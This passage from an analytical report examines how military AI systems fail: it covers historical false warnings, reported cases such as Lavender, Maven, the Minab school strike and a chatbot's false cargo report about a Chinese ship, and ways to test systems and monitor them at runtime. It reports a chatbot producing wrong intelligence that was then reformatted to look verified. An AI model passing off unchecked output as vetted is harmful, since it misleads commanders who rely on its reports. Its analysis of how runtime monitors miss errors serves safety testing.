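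Checking the software's output requires evidence that the software hasn't already interpreted. An analyst who sees the original image can notice that a "tank" has a cutting head, but a commander who reads only a language model's summary has nothing to compare it with. For a converted building like the one in Minab, even the original image isn't enough. Several people can also approve the same mistake if they all rely on the same screen.

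Checking alarms takes time too. In the Brazilian Air Force test described earlier, image analysts took an average of 2.65 minutes per question with the manual at hand. At that rate, one person would need almost 26 hours to check 585 alarms. Looking at a picture is often quicker than consulting a manual, but confirming what a building is used for can take much longer. The same analysts rated the mental demand of writing a reconnaissance report by hand at 6 out of 7. Dantas and colleagues have not yet tested whether AI assistance reduces this load.

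Procedures can weaken review even when the individual reviewer is careful. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation may instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. According to Horowitz and Kahn, an established practice of defaulting to automated settings contributed to the Patriot missile accidents of 2003. In September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

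On balance, the experiments support relying on human review to catch errors only when a trained person can see them in the original evidence and has enough time to look. Even expert radiologists often missed mistakes in images they could examine. Requiring reviewers to record their own answer before they see the software's might help, but Holbrook's participants did this and still deferred to the software. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs push users to verify the output independently.

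Most of this evidence comes from civilians, students and doctors, and Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of AI system don't always apply to another. Armed forces could measure the problem directly by inserting known wrong answers into exercises and counting how many their own analysts catch in the time they would have during an operation.

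## What has gone wrong in military use, and how could an error escalate?

Armed forces have acted, or come close to acting, on confident but wrong computer output since at least 1960. The earliest cases involved software that followed hand-written rules and had no training data. Its designers still made assumptions about what its sensors would pick up, and it failed when those assumptions were wrong.

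### Warning systems before machine learning

On 5 October 1960, a new US radar at Thule in Greenland picked up strong echoes, and its computer classified them as a mass missile attack. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* gives the system's reported certainty as 99.9%. The echoes came from the moon, which was rising over Norway. A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return, which is about 0.03 seconds for a missile 5,000 km away and 2.6 seconds for the moon. The designers hadn't allowed for such late echoes, so the computer calculated that they came from something much closer. Officers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

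This system had only recently entered service, so even a daily event like moonrise was an unfamiliar input. A few weeks of operation would have exposed the problem.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the US had launched one missile and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that five missiles were too few for a first strike, that ground radars had found nothing and that he didn't fully trust the new system. The usual explanation for the error is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle the system's designers had not planned for. Much of this account comes from Petrov's interviews, and historians disagree about how close Soviet leaders came to ordering a response.

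In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile crews acted on their software's wrong classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the classification rules were too broad and that the jet's identification signal was probably not working. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

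The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, later noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights during the campaign, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one flight in 20,000, it would make about two errors over the campaign, and a test with 500 flights would almost certainly find none. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft. The system faced an unfamiliar mix of ordinary jets. The full technical records remain secret.

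### Lavender's training labels

Most public knowledge of Lavender, the Israeli system that gives individuals a risk score, comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine*. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

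Such a system learns from people the army has already labelled as militants. One source told Abraham that the training team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. If that is right, the software would have learned to treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as evidence of membership in an armed group.

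This would be a labelling error, not a failure on unfamiliar input. Rescue workers would be well inside the training distribution, so an OOD detector wouldn't be expected to flag them. Held-out data labelled by the same team wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

The officers also said that a manual check of several hundred names had found 90% correct. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. If the check covered 300 names, sampling error alone would put the number between about 2,400 and 5,000. The true number could be higher if the checkers used the same loose definition. Wartime displacement may have raised the error rate further, but neither the labels nor any later error rates are public.

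### Project Maven in Syria and Somalia

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examines some of the first places where US forces used learned detectors. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi dates Maven's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017.

One strike he describes took place in 2019 in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most surveillance equipment was pointing at Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, named Barakat. He told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

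By this account, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the error was in treating the vehicle as a threat, and nothing suggests that Maven classified it as one. An accurate detector can still add to civilian harm if it shows a commander more vehicles without showing who is inside them.

The algorithms used in Somalia were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of the country, so the training data should at least have covered the landscape. The analysis's headline links the introduction of AI to increased civilian harm, while its summary makes the weaker claim that there is no evidence of AI reducing harm. Neither claim shows that the software caused an increase.

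The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes there in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If the risk to civilians from each strike had stayed constant, harm would have risen by 80% from 2017 to 2019 without any contribution from software. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US wars, which also suggests that permissive rules contributed to the harm.

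A fair test would compare the number of civilians harmed in similar strikes with and without Maven. As Shabibi notes, the number of strikes that used Maven is secret, so outsiders can't run this test or check any official claim that Maven made strikes safer.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Other counts go as high as 175.

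Most of the reporting points to old data as the cause of the strike, though many people have called it an AI failure. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, took the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that the strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime.

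An analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting. Staff later reviewed the site several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

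The New York Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old, but its age can't fully explain the mistake. A picture from 2019 should have shown a wall that went up around 2016, so if both dates are right, someone either didn't look closely or didn't realise what the wall meant.

AI's role is much less clear. Maven used Claude to rank targets, as Livingstone reported, but no public evidence shows whether Claude ranked this one or what information it was given. If the entry read "naval compound", the text contained nothing unusual for an OOD detector to flag, and the model could have ranked the target sensibly from that description and still helped to destroy a school.

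Sources who spoke to Semafor blamed people for the strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that human reviewers would normally have checked targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images from different dates. It is not known whether anyone asked for such a comparison, but it might well have revealed the new walls and the school's separate entrance, so more use of software could have prevented the error. Some targeting experts also want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps, which would refer any mismatch to a person.

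Later reporting gave AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to Erfan's (2026) account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The headline overstates AI's role, since overreliance on AI was one of four causes.

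"Overreliance" could mean that a model gave a wrong answer, or that people skipped checks because software had sped up everything else. The second meaning better fits Erfan's account, in which the military relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a thorough check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 analysts a full eight-hour shift. If only 1% of the entries were out of date, ten of those targets would be wrong.

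Staff cuts would have made such checks harder. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes another unreleased Pentagon report, on the department's centre for protecting civilians. The centre had cut most of its staff and scrapped a database while developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

No official finding had been published by mid-October. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. A UN fact-finding mission published its own conclusions in September, including that the school was "clearly identifiable", but the US State Department said the mission's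 report wasn't credible.

Determining AI's role would mainly require knowing whether software proposed the site, what it showed the reviewers, and whether CENTCOM took the optional extra step of vetting the intelligence behind the target. In late November, former officials told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed. That account is consistent with everything reported about Minab, because a program also works as programmed when it correctly processes an outdated entry.

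### The Chinese ship

In a second case from the same war, a model's answer does seem to have been wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. In spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air.

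An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Shortly before the planned U.S. intercept of the ship, officials looked more closely at the report and called off the operation.

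The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Someone who reads a claim in a chatbot's reply knows where it came from and might ask for evidence, but the same claim in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has checked the sources.

It isn't known whether the question was unfamiliar to the model. A manifest can contain trade codes and technical part names, and many parts have both civilian and nuclear uses. The model may have lacked the knowledge to interpret them, invented a link, or drawn too firm a conclusion from ambiguous evidence. Nobody has published its original reply, which may have included doubts that were lost in the rewriting. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

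The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, so the account rests entirely on the four sources. Some retellings change it. TechSpot's subheading says the military "nearly attacked" the ship, whereas the sources described a boarding. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the special operations analyst with finding the error. But according to the CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), that analyst wrote the report and other officials found the problem. The difference matters because it means the error was caught when people who hadn't used the chatbot checked the report.

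They could easily have looked too late. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no shared guidelines for catching them, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

### From a false alarm to a decision

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". For an error to start a war, the software must first give a confident but wrong reading of a rare event. Leaders must then act on it because they have too little time to check, and an opponent must respond with force.

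The first part is quite likely for the same reason that most of an OOD detector's alarms can be false, which is that the real event is rare. Let $p$ be the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day, $s$ the chance that the warning system detects it, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. If an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

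The table uses invented numbers, with a system that detects 99.9% of attacks.

| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Crisis, false alarms unchanged | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, more false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 17% |

An officer should doubt an alarm from even a very good system in peacetime, as Petrov did, but has good reason to take the same alarm seriously in a crisis. However, the system's false-alarm rate was measured in peacetime, and a crisis changes its inputs. Aircraft disperse, missile crews leave their bases and both sides jam each other's sensors. If that makes false alarms 50 times as common, the officer will think the alarm is 91% likely to be real when the true figure is 17%. This distribution shift happens when a mistake would do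 the most harm. Nobody could have measured the new rate in advance because, as Scharre pointed out, there are no data on nuclear war.

A second sensor can help a great deal. If two sensors each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will do so on only one day in a million. Even in peacetime, a joint alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. But if one fault affects both sensors, a joint alarm is hardly more reliable than a single one.

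*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) gives a historical example of such a shared fault. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in a live US warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the alarm for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies everything that the sensors would show. Recognising the mistake required someone who could use information from outside that data.

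An OOD detector would not have helped, because a training tape is meant to resemble the attacks that a system has learned to recognise. In 1979, officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. An AI system connected directly to those stations could also have detected the discrepancy, perhaps faster. The danger therefore depends on where the false data enter, and is greatest when software receives a single combined feed and passes on a single conclusion.

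### Time to check

A missile attack leaves a leader minutes to decide how to respond. The pressure is worst under *launch on warning*, a policy of firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first enemy warhead explodes, so that the missiles aren't destroyed on the ground. If the sensors are wrong, the country starts a war by responding to an attack that never happened.

Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily solve this. Lin describes an automated chain that begins with satellites and radars and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. A human would be "in the loop" but would know only what the software had supplied, and automation bias would make its advice even harder to reject. He also notes that official promises of human control clearly cover the decision to launch, but it is unclear whether they cover the assessment of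 early warnings.

The advisers around a leader may not help either. A Carnegie Endowment (2024) analysis argues that AI could improve deliberation in a crisis by widening the range of options, although considering more options takes time. AI could also worsen deliberation if people trust the software so much that they converge on its answer and hesitate to challenge it.

Neither of the 2026 incidents involved this kind of deadline. The United States chose when to start the war and how many targets to strike on the first day, and a cargo ship takes days to reach port. Commanders could have spent several more hours checking the school or the manifest with little military disadvantage. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at Carnegie, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Armed forces can remove time pressure they create themselves, unlike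 the deadline set by a missile already in flight.

### The opponent's response

The last step in the argument is the least certain. In an earlier case, on 7 May 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. US officials said they had meant to hit a different building but used a faulty method to locate it, and that their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China rejected this explanation and protesters attacked US diplomatic buildings, but China did not respond with force. A mistaken boarding in 2026 would have killed fewer people, or nobody, so "almost started a war" is probably too strong.

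One case can't show that restraint is the rule, though. In 1999, China had no reason to think the bombing was the start of an attack on its forces. A country that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike has a much stronger reason to respond quickly.

That fear can also arise when the software makes no mistake. Lin points out that missile submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, so an AI system that could locate them would make a first strike more tempting. In another of his scenarios, one side lets AI attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If the other side also depends on those satellites for its nuclear forces, it may think a much larger attack has begun. Testing a model for errors wouldn't reduce either risk.

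The record of past false alarms is only mildly reassuring. People caught the errors of 1960, 1979 and 1983, but three successes in three attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. Governments may also have kept other cases secret.

Wider use also raises the risk, because the effects of each step multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one serious false reading occurs each year, 5% of such readings survive the checks, 10% of those lead to an action that looks like an attack, and 10% of those actions lead to war. The annual risk of war is then 1 in 2,000. If wider use of AI produces ten times as many false readings, and haste doubles the share that survives the checks, the risk rises to 1 in 100. A small error rate can therefore become dangerous as use grows, even if no single model gets worse.

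### Could AI reduce false alarms?

People also make mistakes under pressure, and some of the errors above came from crude rules that a learned system might improve on. Lin finds that most recent writing on AI and nuclear weapons is negative, and thinks it covers only a small part of what analysts should discuss. He calls the idea of letting a computer decide on a launch absurd, and sees no serious proposal to do so. At the other extreme, staff almost certainly use autocomplete when writing reports, and nobody objects.

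Most real proposals fall in between. AI could predict which missile parts are about to fail, plan a cruise missile's route before a war, or combine data from sensors that watch for an air attack. Lin considers a use less risky if the stakes are low, people have time to review the output, there is a clear way to judge whether it is right, and operators can isolate the system when it fails. Predicting part failures does well on these criteria because mechanics can inspect a part before they replace it. Judging whether an attack has begun does badly on nearly all of them. Lin doubts that treaties could enforce such limits, since inspectors can't easily tell what a computer is doing, and recommends that countries restrain themselves.

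For early warning, he accepts that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster, which would support Mineiro's argument that AI gives a president more time to think. He adds that AI could also produce more false signs of attack in some circumstances.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the cause of the false alarm. A learned system would soon have thousands of examples of the rising moon, and the 41,000 flights over Iraq could have taught a classifier a lot about friendly aircraft. It would have far fewer examples of sunlight striking clouds at an unusual angle, and none of a cause that hadn't occurred before. AI could therefore eliminate many routine false alarms and leave mainly the unusual ones. Officers would see fewer alarms and have more reason to believe each one, which would be an improvement only if they could still recognise the false ones.

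A country's forces also affect how much evidence its warning system can require before raising an alarm. Lin argues that giving up missiles in fixed silos would reduce the danger from false alarms, because nobody would need to launch those missiles before they were hit. A country that relies on submarines can wait for confirmation, so it can set a high threshold and accept that its software will sometimes miss the first signs of an attack. A country that plans to launch on warning needs a low threshold and a fast answer, so it would gain the most from AI's speed but have the least time to discover an error.

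## How can engineers and testers keep a system within its tested limits?

Because detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs and people overlook many of the resulting errors, engineers also restrict the conditions in which a system may be used. They write down these conditions, test the system under them, check during use that they still hold, and decide in advance what happens when they don't.

### Writing down the limits

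Engineers who build automated vehicles call the conditions in which a system should work its *operational design domain*, or design domain. The EU's aviation safety agency applies the same idea to learned systems, with limits on conditions such as environment, location and time of day. Dario and colleagues use a design domain for software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. It requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway with standard markings. The aircraft must also be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. A target classifier's design domain could cover sensors, viewing angles, regions, seasons and vehicle types.

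A system's *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which testers have found it good enough to use. If designers include snow in the design domain but nobody has tested the system in snow, then snow isn't yet part of the operating envelope.

The training distribution also differs from the design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows the world as a large area that contains the design domain. The model has learned a smaller region within that domain, and the region has gaps. The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. For each case, the table adds a military example using a vehicle detector meant for northern Europe and trained mostly in summer.

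| Where the input lies | Traffic signs | Military vehicles | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the design domain | A Chinese sign | A tank in a desert | Don't use the system there |
| Inside it, with little training data | A rare sign | A tank under snow | Collect more images |
| Inside it, with enough data but badly learned | A sign the training settings caused the model to miss | A common truck it labels as artillery | Change the training |

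The drawing leaves out inputs that are in the training data but outside the design domain, and these can be common. Of the 12,212 training images for the landing software, only 64% met the position and angle limits. An OOD detector trained on the full set could have accepted images like the other 36% as familiar, although nobody intended the software to work on them.

The envelope is harder to define for a learned system than for an aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that an aircraft's performance usually changes smoothly within its limits, and that physics predicts the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. A learned system's failures can be scattered throughout the conditions of interest, and usually no theory predicts where. Its envelope is therefore a list of conditions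 with measured error rates, which doesn't guarantee that every input inside it is safe.

### Recording what the training data cover

Testers need to know what data a system was trained on. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires test strategies to include *data cards* and *model cards*. A data card describes where the data came from and how people collected and labelled them. A model card describes the model's purpose, performance and known limits.

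These cards would be much more useful if they listed the number of images for each combination of conditions. Suppose an army cares about four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three sensors and three viewing angles, which makes 144 combinations. If a set of 10,000 images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 69. But if 90% of the images came from ten combinations, the other 134 would average about seven each.

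Hodge and colleagues recommend that training data cover the whole design domain and nothing outside it. Dario and colleagues discarded over a third of their training images because they fell outside the domain. But data from outside the domain can sometimes help. In the radar study described earlier, adding strong artificial noise to the training images greatly improved accuracy on real ones, even though real images contained no such noise.

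Reliable labels matter for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as well as classification. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 OOD detection methods, which found that the methods performed clearly worse when the training labels were unreliable. Many couldn't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong. Project Maven's inconsistent early labels could therefore have weakened any detector built on them.

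### Testing in changed conditions

The Department of Defense manual calls for an independent test set that developers never see. If developers know the test images, they can adjust the system until it does well on them without improving it elsewhere. The set must include out-of-distribution examples and allow for faulty inputs, and it should grow over time.

Results are most useful when testers report them by condition, since an average can hide a condition in which the system nearly always fails. Testing each condition separately takes a lot of data. If a system makes no errors on 30 images from one condition, its true error rate there could still be as high as about 10%. With no errors on 300 images, the upper limit falls to about 1%, but testers would need 43,200 images to cover all 144 combinations. Most armies would have to start with the conditions that are most likely, or in which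 an error would do the most harm.

A system kept within its tested limits could still fail between the tested conditions. Conventional test plans measure performance at selected points and assume that it changes smoothly between them. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that this assumption makes learned systems look more predictable than they are. For example, a classifier that works at viewing angles of 20 and 40 degrees might fail at 30.

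The guidebook therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers can use software that searches for failures, using each result to choose the next test. It might start with an image that the classifier labels correctly, then vary the angle and lighting in whichever direction lowers the score for the correct label. These tools need a realistic simulation, and they can find only the failures that the simulation can reproduce. Sometimes testers can instead prove mathematically that the error will not exceed a certain size.

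Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors also need testing. Hodge and colleagues advise giving developers a numerical target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, because nobody can test whether a detector is "robust" without one.

### Field trials and readiness

A test set that seems new may contain near-copies of the training data. Dario and colleagues would have had this problem if they had divided their images at random, because pictures of the same runway are very similar. They instead assigned each runway to only one set, with 22 for training, five for checking the model during development and 79 for the final test. An army could likewise reserve every image from one region or one type of sensor for testing.

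In a field trial, the number of places tested matters more than the number of images collected. If a system works in all five places where an army tests it, it could still fail in up to 45% of similar places, even if each trial produced thousands of images.

Field trials can also include users. Under the manual, testers evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it goes outside its expected limits. They also evaluate whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour. But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. The guidebook describes generative AI testing as still in its infancy.

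Armed forces often summarise progress with *technology readiness levels*, a scale from 1 (someone has observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has proved itself in operations). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, object that an AI model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution. They propose adding five criteria, and a system would have to meet a minimum standard on each:

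- **Alignment:** its behaviour fits commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- **Justified confidence:** test evidence supports relying on it, including under stress.
- **Governance:** someone is responsible for monitoring it, updating it and shutting it down.
- **Data readiness:** its data are accurate and varied enough for the mission.
- **Human readiness:** operators have the training and procedures to use it properly.

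This would make it harder to call a system ready because of one successful demonstration. However, Browne and Bailey set no numerical minimums, and they accept that judging alignment is partly subjective. A single verdict could also have the same problem as current readiness levels, because a classifier may be ready for oblique views of a desert but not for overhead views of a forest. A separate verdict for each set of conditions would avoid this problem.

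### A runtime-monitoring study

A *runtime monitor* checks during use whether a system is still inside its envelope. Dario and colleagues tested three kinds on their runway detector:

- **The conditions monitor** compares the aircraft's position and angles with the limits in the design domain. It uses other instruments, such as satellite navigation, and doesn't examine the image.
- **The image monitor** measures brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and the number of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
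- **The model monitor** records the range of values in the network's last layer when it detects training runways correctly. It rejects a detection if the new values fall outside that range.

The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks the operating conditions, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks the image. Both run before the detector, so they can reject an image without running the detector on it. The out-of-model-scope monitor has to wait for the detector's result.

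The detector was a small network trained on 6,410 artificial images made with Google Earth Studio. The main test used 2,212 more, each showing one runway. The detector's answer counted as correct only if it gave just one box, and the overlap between that box and the runway's true box was at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Its reported recall of 78.1% implies that it missed the runway in at least 21.9%, so the two figures disagree slightly.

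The table gives shares of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
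| Conditions and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors, and each caught some that the others missed. But they rejected 41% of all the images, most of which the detector had got right. They reduced undetected errors to 10.5% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced them to 12.0%. A pilot would have had little more reason to trust an answer from the monitored system than one from the detector alone, since 17.7% of the accepted answers were still wrong.

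These figures slightly understate how well the conditions monitor works, because it is designed to enforce the limits, not to predict errors. If the aircraft is outside the approach path, the monitor should reject the image even if the detector finds the runway. The image monitor was also deliberately simple.

In a second test, Dario and colleagues distorted the images in five ways, each at three strengths. The conditions monitor couldn't help because the aircraft's position hadn't changed. The table shows four of the 15 results, again as shares of all images.

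| Distortion | Wrong without monitors | Wrong and accepted by image monitor | Wrong and accepted by model monitor | Right but rejected by image monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0% | 28.0% | 67.9% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 76.9% | 18.4% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 32.6% | 13.4% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 21.3% | 66.6% |

The image monitor effectively switched the detector off on noisy images. That was sensible for strong noise, but under mild noise the detector was still right on about two-thirds of the images. Neither monitor caught medium frosted blur. The model monitor, the most selective on ordinary images, missed most errors on all four kinds of distorted image. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

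### What transfers to military use

The conditions monitor is probably the most useful idea for armed forces. A drone usually records its altitude, position, camera angle and sensor type, so software can compare these with the tested conditions without interpreting the picture. In the Air Force test that Simpson described, a rule that allowed only oblique views from the original sensor would have rejected the overhead images, whatever the classifier's confidence score. Such rules are also easy to explain to operators and to check before use.

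Buyers of military decision-support systems can also use this method to measure monitors. They can ask how many wrong answers a monitor stops, how many it lets through and how many correct answers it blocks, and then compare the result with rejecting answers at random.

The landing system's numbers don't apply to military classifiers, because it looks for one kind of undisguised object in a mapped location, while a military classifier may have to distinguish dozens of vehicles that an opponent is trying to hide. A new type of launcher seen from an approved angle in clear weather would satisfy every rule about conditions, even though the classifier was never trained on it. An opponent may also jam satellite navigation, which could cause the conditions monitor to lose its data or receive false positions.

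Language models need another kind of limit. A developer could restrict a tool to tasks it has passed tests on, such as summarising reports in one language, and block requests to plan strikes. This would keep some users from accidentally giving the tool untested tasks. It wouldn't show whether the summary of a particular report was accurate, and a user could still phrase a planning question as a request for a summary.

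### DARPA's attempt to build competence alerts

DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* programme aimed to make learning systems assess their own competence and describe it in terms people could understand. In 2019, four companies won contracts totalling $20.9 million. DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations on military platforms. According to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020), the goals included alerting users in real time when a task moved outside a system's competence and they needed to step in.

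BAE Systems delivered software called MindfuL, which sorts past scenes by conditions such as "dark" or "rain" and records how well the system it monitors performed in each. During use, MindfuL calculates how much the new scene differs from these records. If the difference is statistically significant, it alerts the operator and can recommend switching to manual control. MindfuL has to interact with the monitored system while that system is training, but during live use it needs only the sensor data that system receives.

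Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, report BAE's results from the programme's second year. They trained a network to judge the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. A simulator produced 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow and night, half of them for training. They used three of the programme's measures:

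- **Coverage:** the software identified over 95% of the conditions that affected performance.
- **Correctness:** it predicted which of several internal patterns of activity the network would use 90% of the time.
- **Fidelity:** its predictions of performance scored 80% when it used a few broad conditions and 99% when it used all the detail available.

A fourth measure, reliability, is how often the system meets the operator's requirements, but Planer and Sierchio give no figure for it.

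These results are good, but they come from a simulation in which the designers chose the weather. They don't show how often the software would recognise a condition that nobody had simulated, or how many false alarms an operator would get. Planer and Sierchio also write that the software suggests an alternative when the chance of failure is above 99%. Taken literally, an operator would get no suggestion at a 50% chance of failure, which is far too late for most military uses.

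DARPA's *CAML* page lists the programme as complete but gives no results, and there seems to be no public evidence that a fielded military system uses its alerts. The programme produced working prototypes, but it is unknown whether they would have caught a case like the Air Force's overhead missiles.

Later work shows why real-time alerts are difficult. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues had a simulated surveillance drone predict its own performance by running 25 simulated one-minute missions. The drone reported very good confidence that it would finish with at least 40% of its battery in calm air, and very bad confidence in a wind of about 7 metres per second. These predictions could help an operator decide whether to launch. But the calculation took about 47 seconds, and a change in the weather could make the result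 out of date. A fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so it can't stop to recalculate as a ground robot can.

An assessment like this can also be wrong. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) stresses the difference between a system's estimate of its competence and its actual competence. The drone's estimate depends on how well its simulator represents the real wind.

### What happens after an alarm

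An alarm is useful only if the unit has a better option than following the doubtful answer. The manual requires testers to support features such as automatic alerts, automatic shutdown and a return to an earlier version or safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but probably not if the unit has moved to a jungle, because the earlier version may not have been trained on jungle data either.

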